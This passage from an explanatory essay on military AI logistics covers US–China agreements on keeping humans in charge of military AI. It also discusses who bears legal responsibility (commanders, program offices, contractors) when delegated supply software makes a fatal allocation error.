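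"Involved" is also weaker than "approve". A commander who sets the limits on Monday is arguably involved in every delivery the software makes that week. On that reading, both countries could delegate most supply decisions and still keep the promise.

It would be hard to hold the United States or China to Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. President Biden's understanding with Xi two years earlier was narrower but clearer. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), the White House said in writing that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human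 control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A less noticed agreement between China and the United States could matter more for military supply. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If one side's software sent blood and fuel towards a disputed coast as a precaution, an officer could use such a channel to explain the move within hours, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

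### Who answers for a bad order?

Suppose a brigade's software sends the last fuel tanker to Bravo Company. Nobody approved the order, because it was within the limits for acting without human approval. Charlie Company then runs out of fuel under fire, and eight soldiers die.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if the software they use places a depot illegally close to a town. It is harder to hold an individual responsible. Military law makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent. But software can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show what the commander personally did wrong.

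Under US Army doctrine, a commander who delegates authority still keeps the responsibility. The commander therefore has to explain Charlie's shortage to the general, but the doctrine doesn't determine who deserves punishment. To convict an officer of dereliction of duty, a court-martial needs proof of at least negligence. A commander who used tested software, set sensible limits and read the weekly logs would probably not be convicted, but one who left the software running after three companies had reported stuck fuel gauges might be.

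The program office may have made the more important mistake. It decides what to test, and months before this commander arrived, it may have set the number that gave Charlie's shortage too little weight. Its officials seldom face personal consequences for such errors. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, Feres v. United States, soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. Audits are a more realistic check, but blame is easily divided among offices. The fault in the Army's forecasts for tank parts lasted almost three years, although both the depot and the agency had chances to catch it.

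Suppliers also have some protection. Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who died after a crash because he couldn't get out through an escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

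That test suits a formula better than an AI agent. If the Army specified exactly how to rank the companies' shortages and the program followed those instructions, the supplier has a good defense. If an agent learned its own ranking method in training, it is much less clear what precise specification the Army approved. A supplier that wants protection therefore has a reason to document what its software does and disclose test failures. Both would also help the brigade.

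Recent contract policy gives the government more control and should also give it more of the responsibility. The January strategy requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", so a supplier could not forbid the Army to run a planning model without human approval. Fudan University describes a further condition in NSPM-11, under which no company may be able to disable or "materially modify" an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off an army's logistics software during a war, but it also means the supplier may need permission to fix an error, such as a program reading litres as gallons. If an official is slow to approve the fix, that official should be accountable for fuel deliveries that arrive late as a result.
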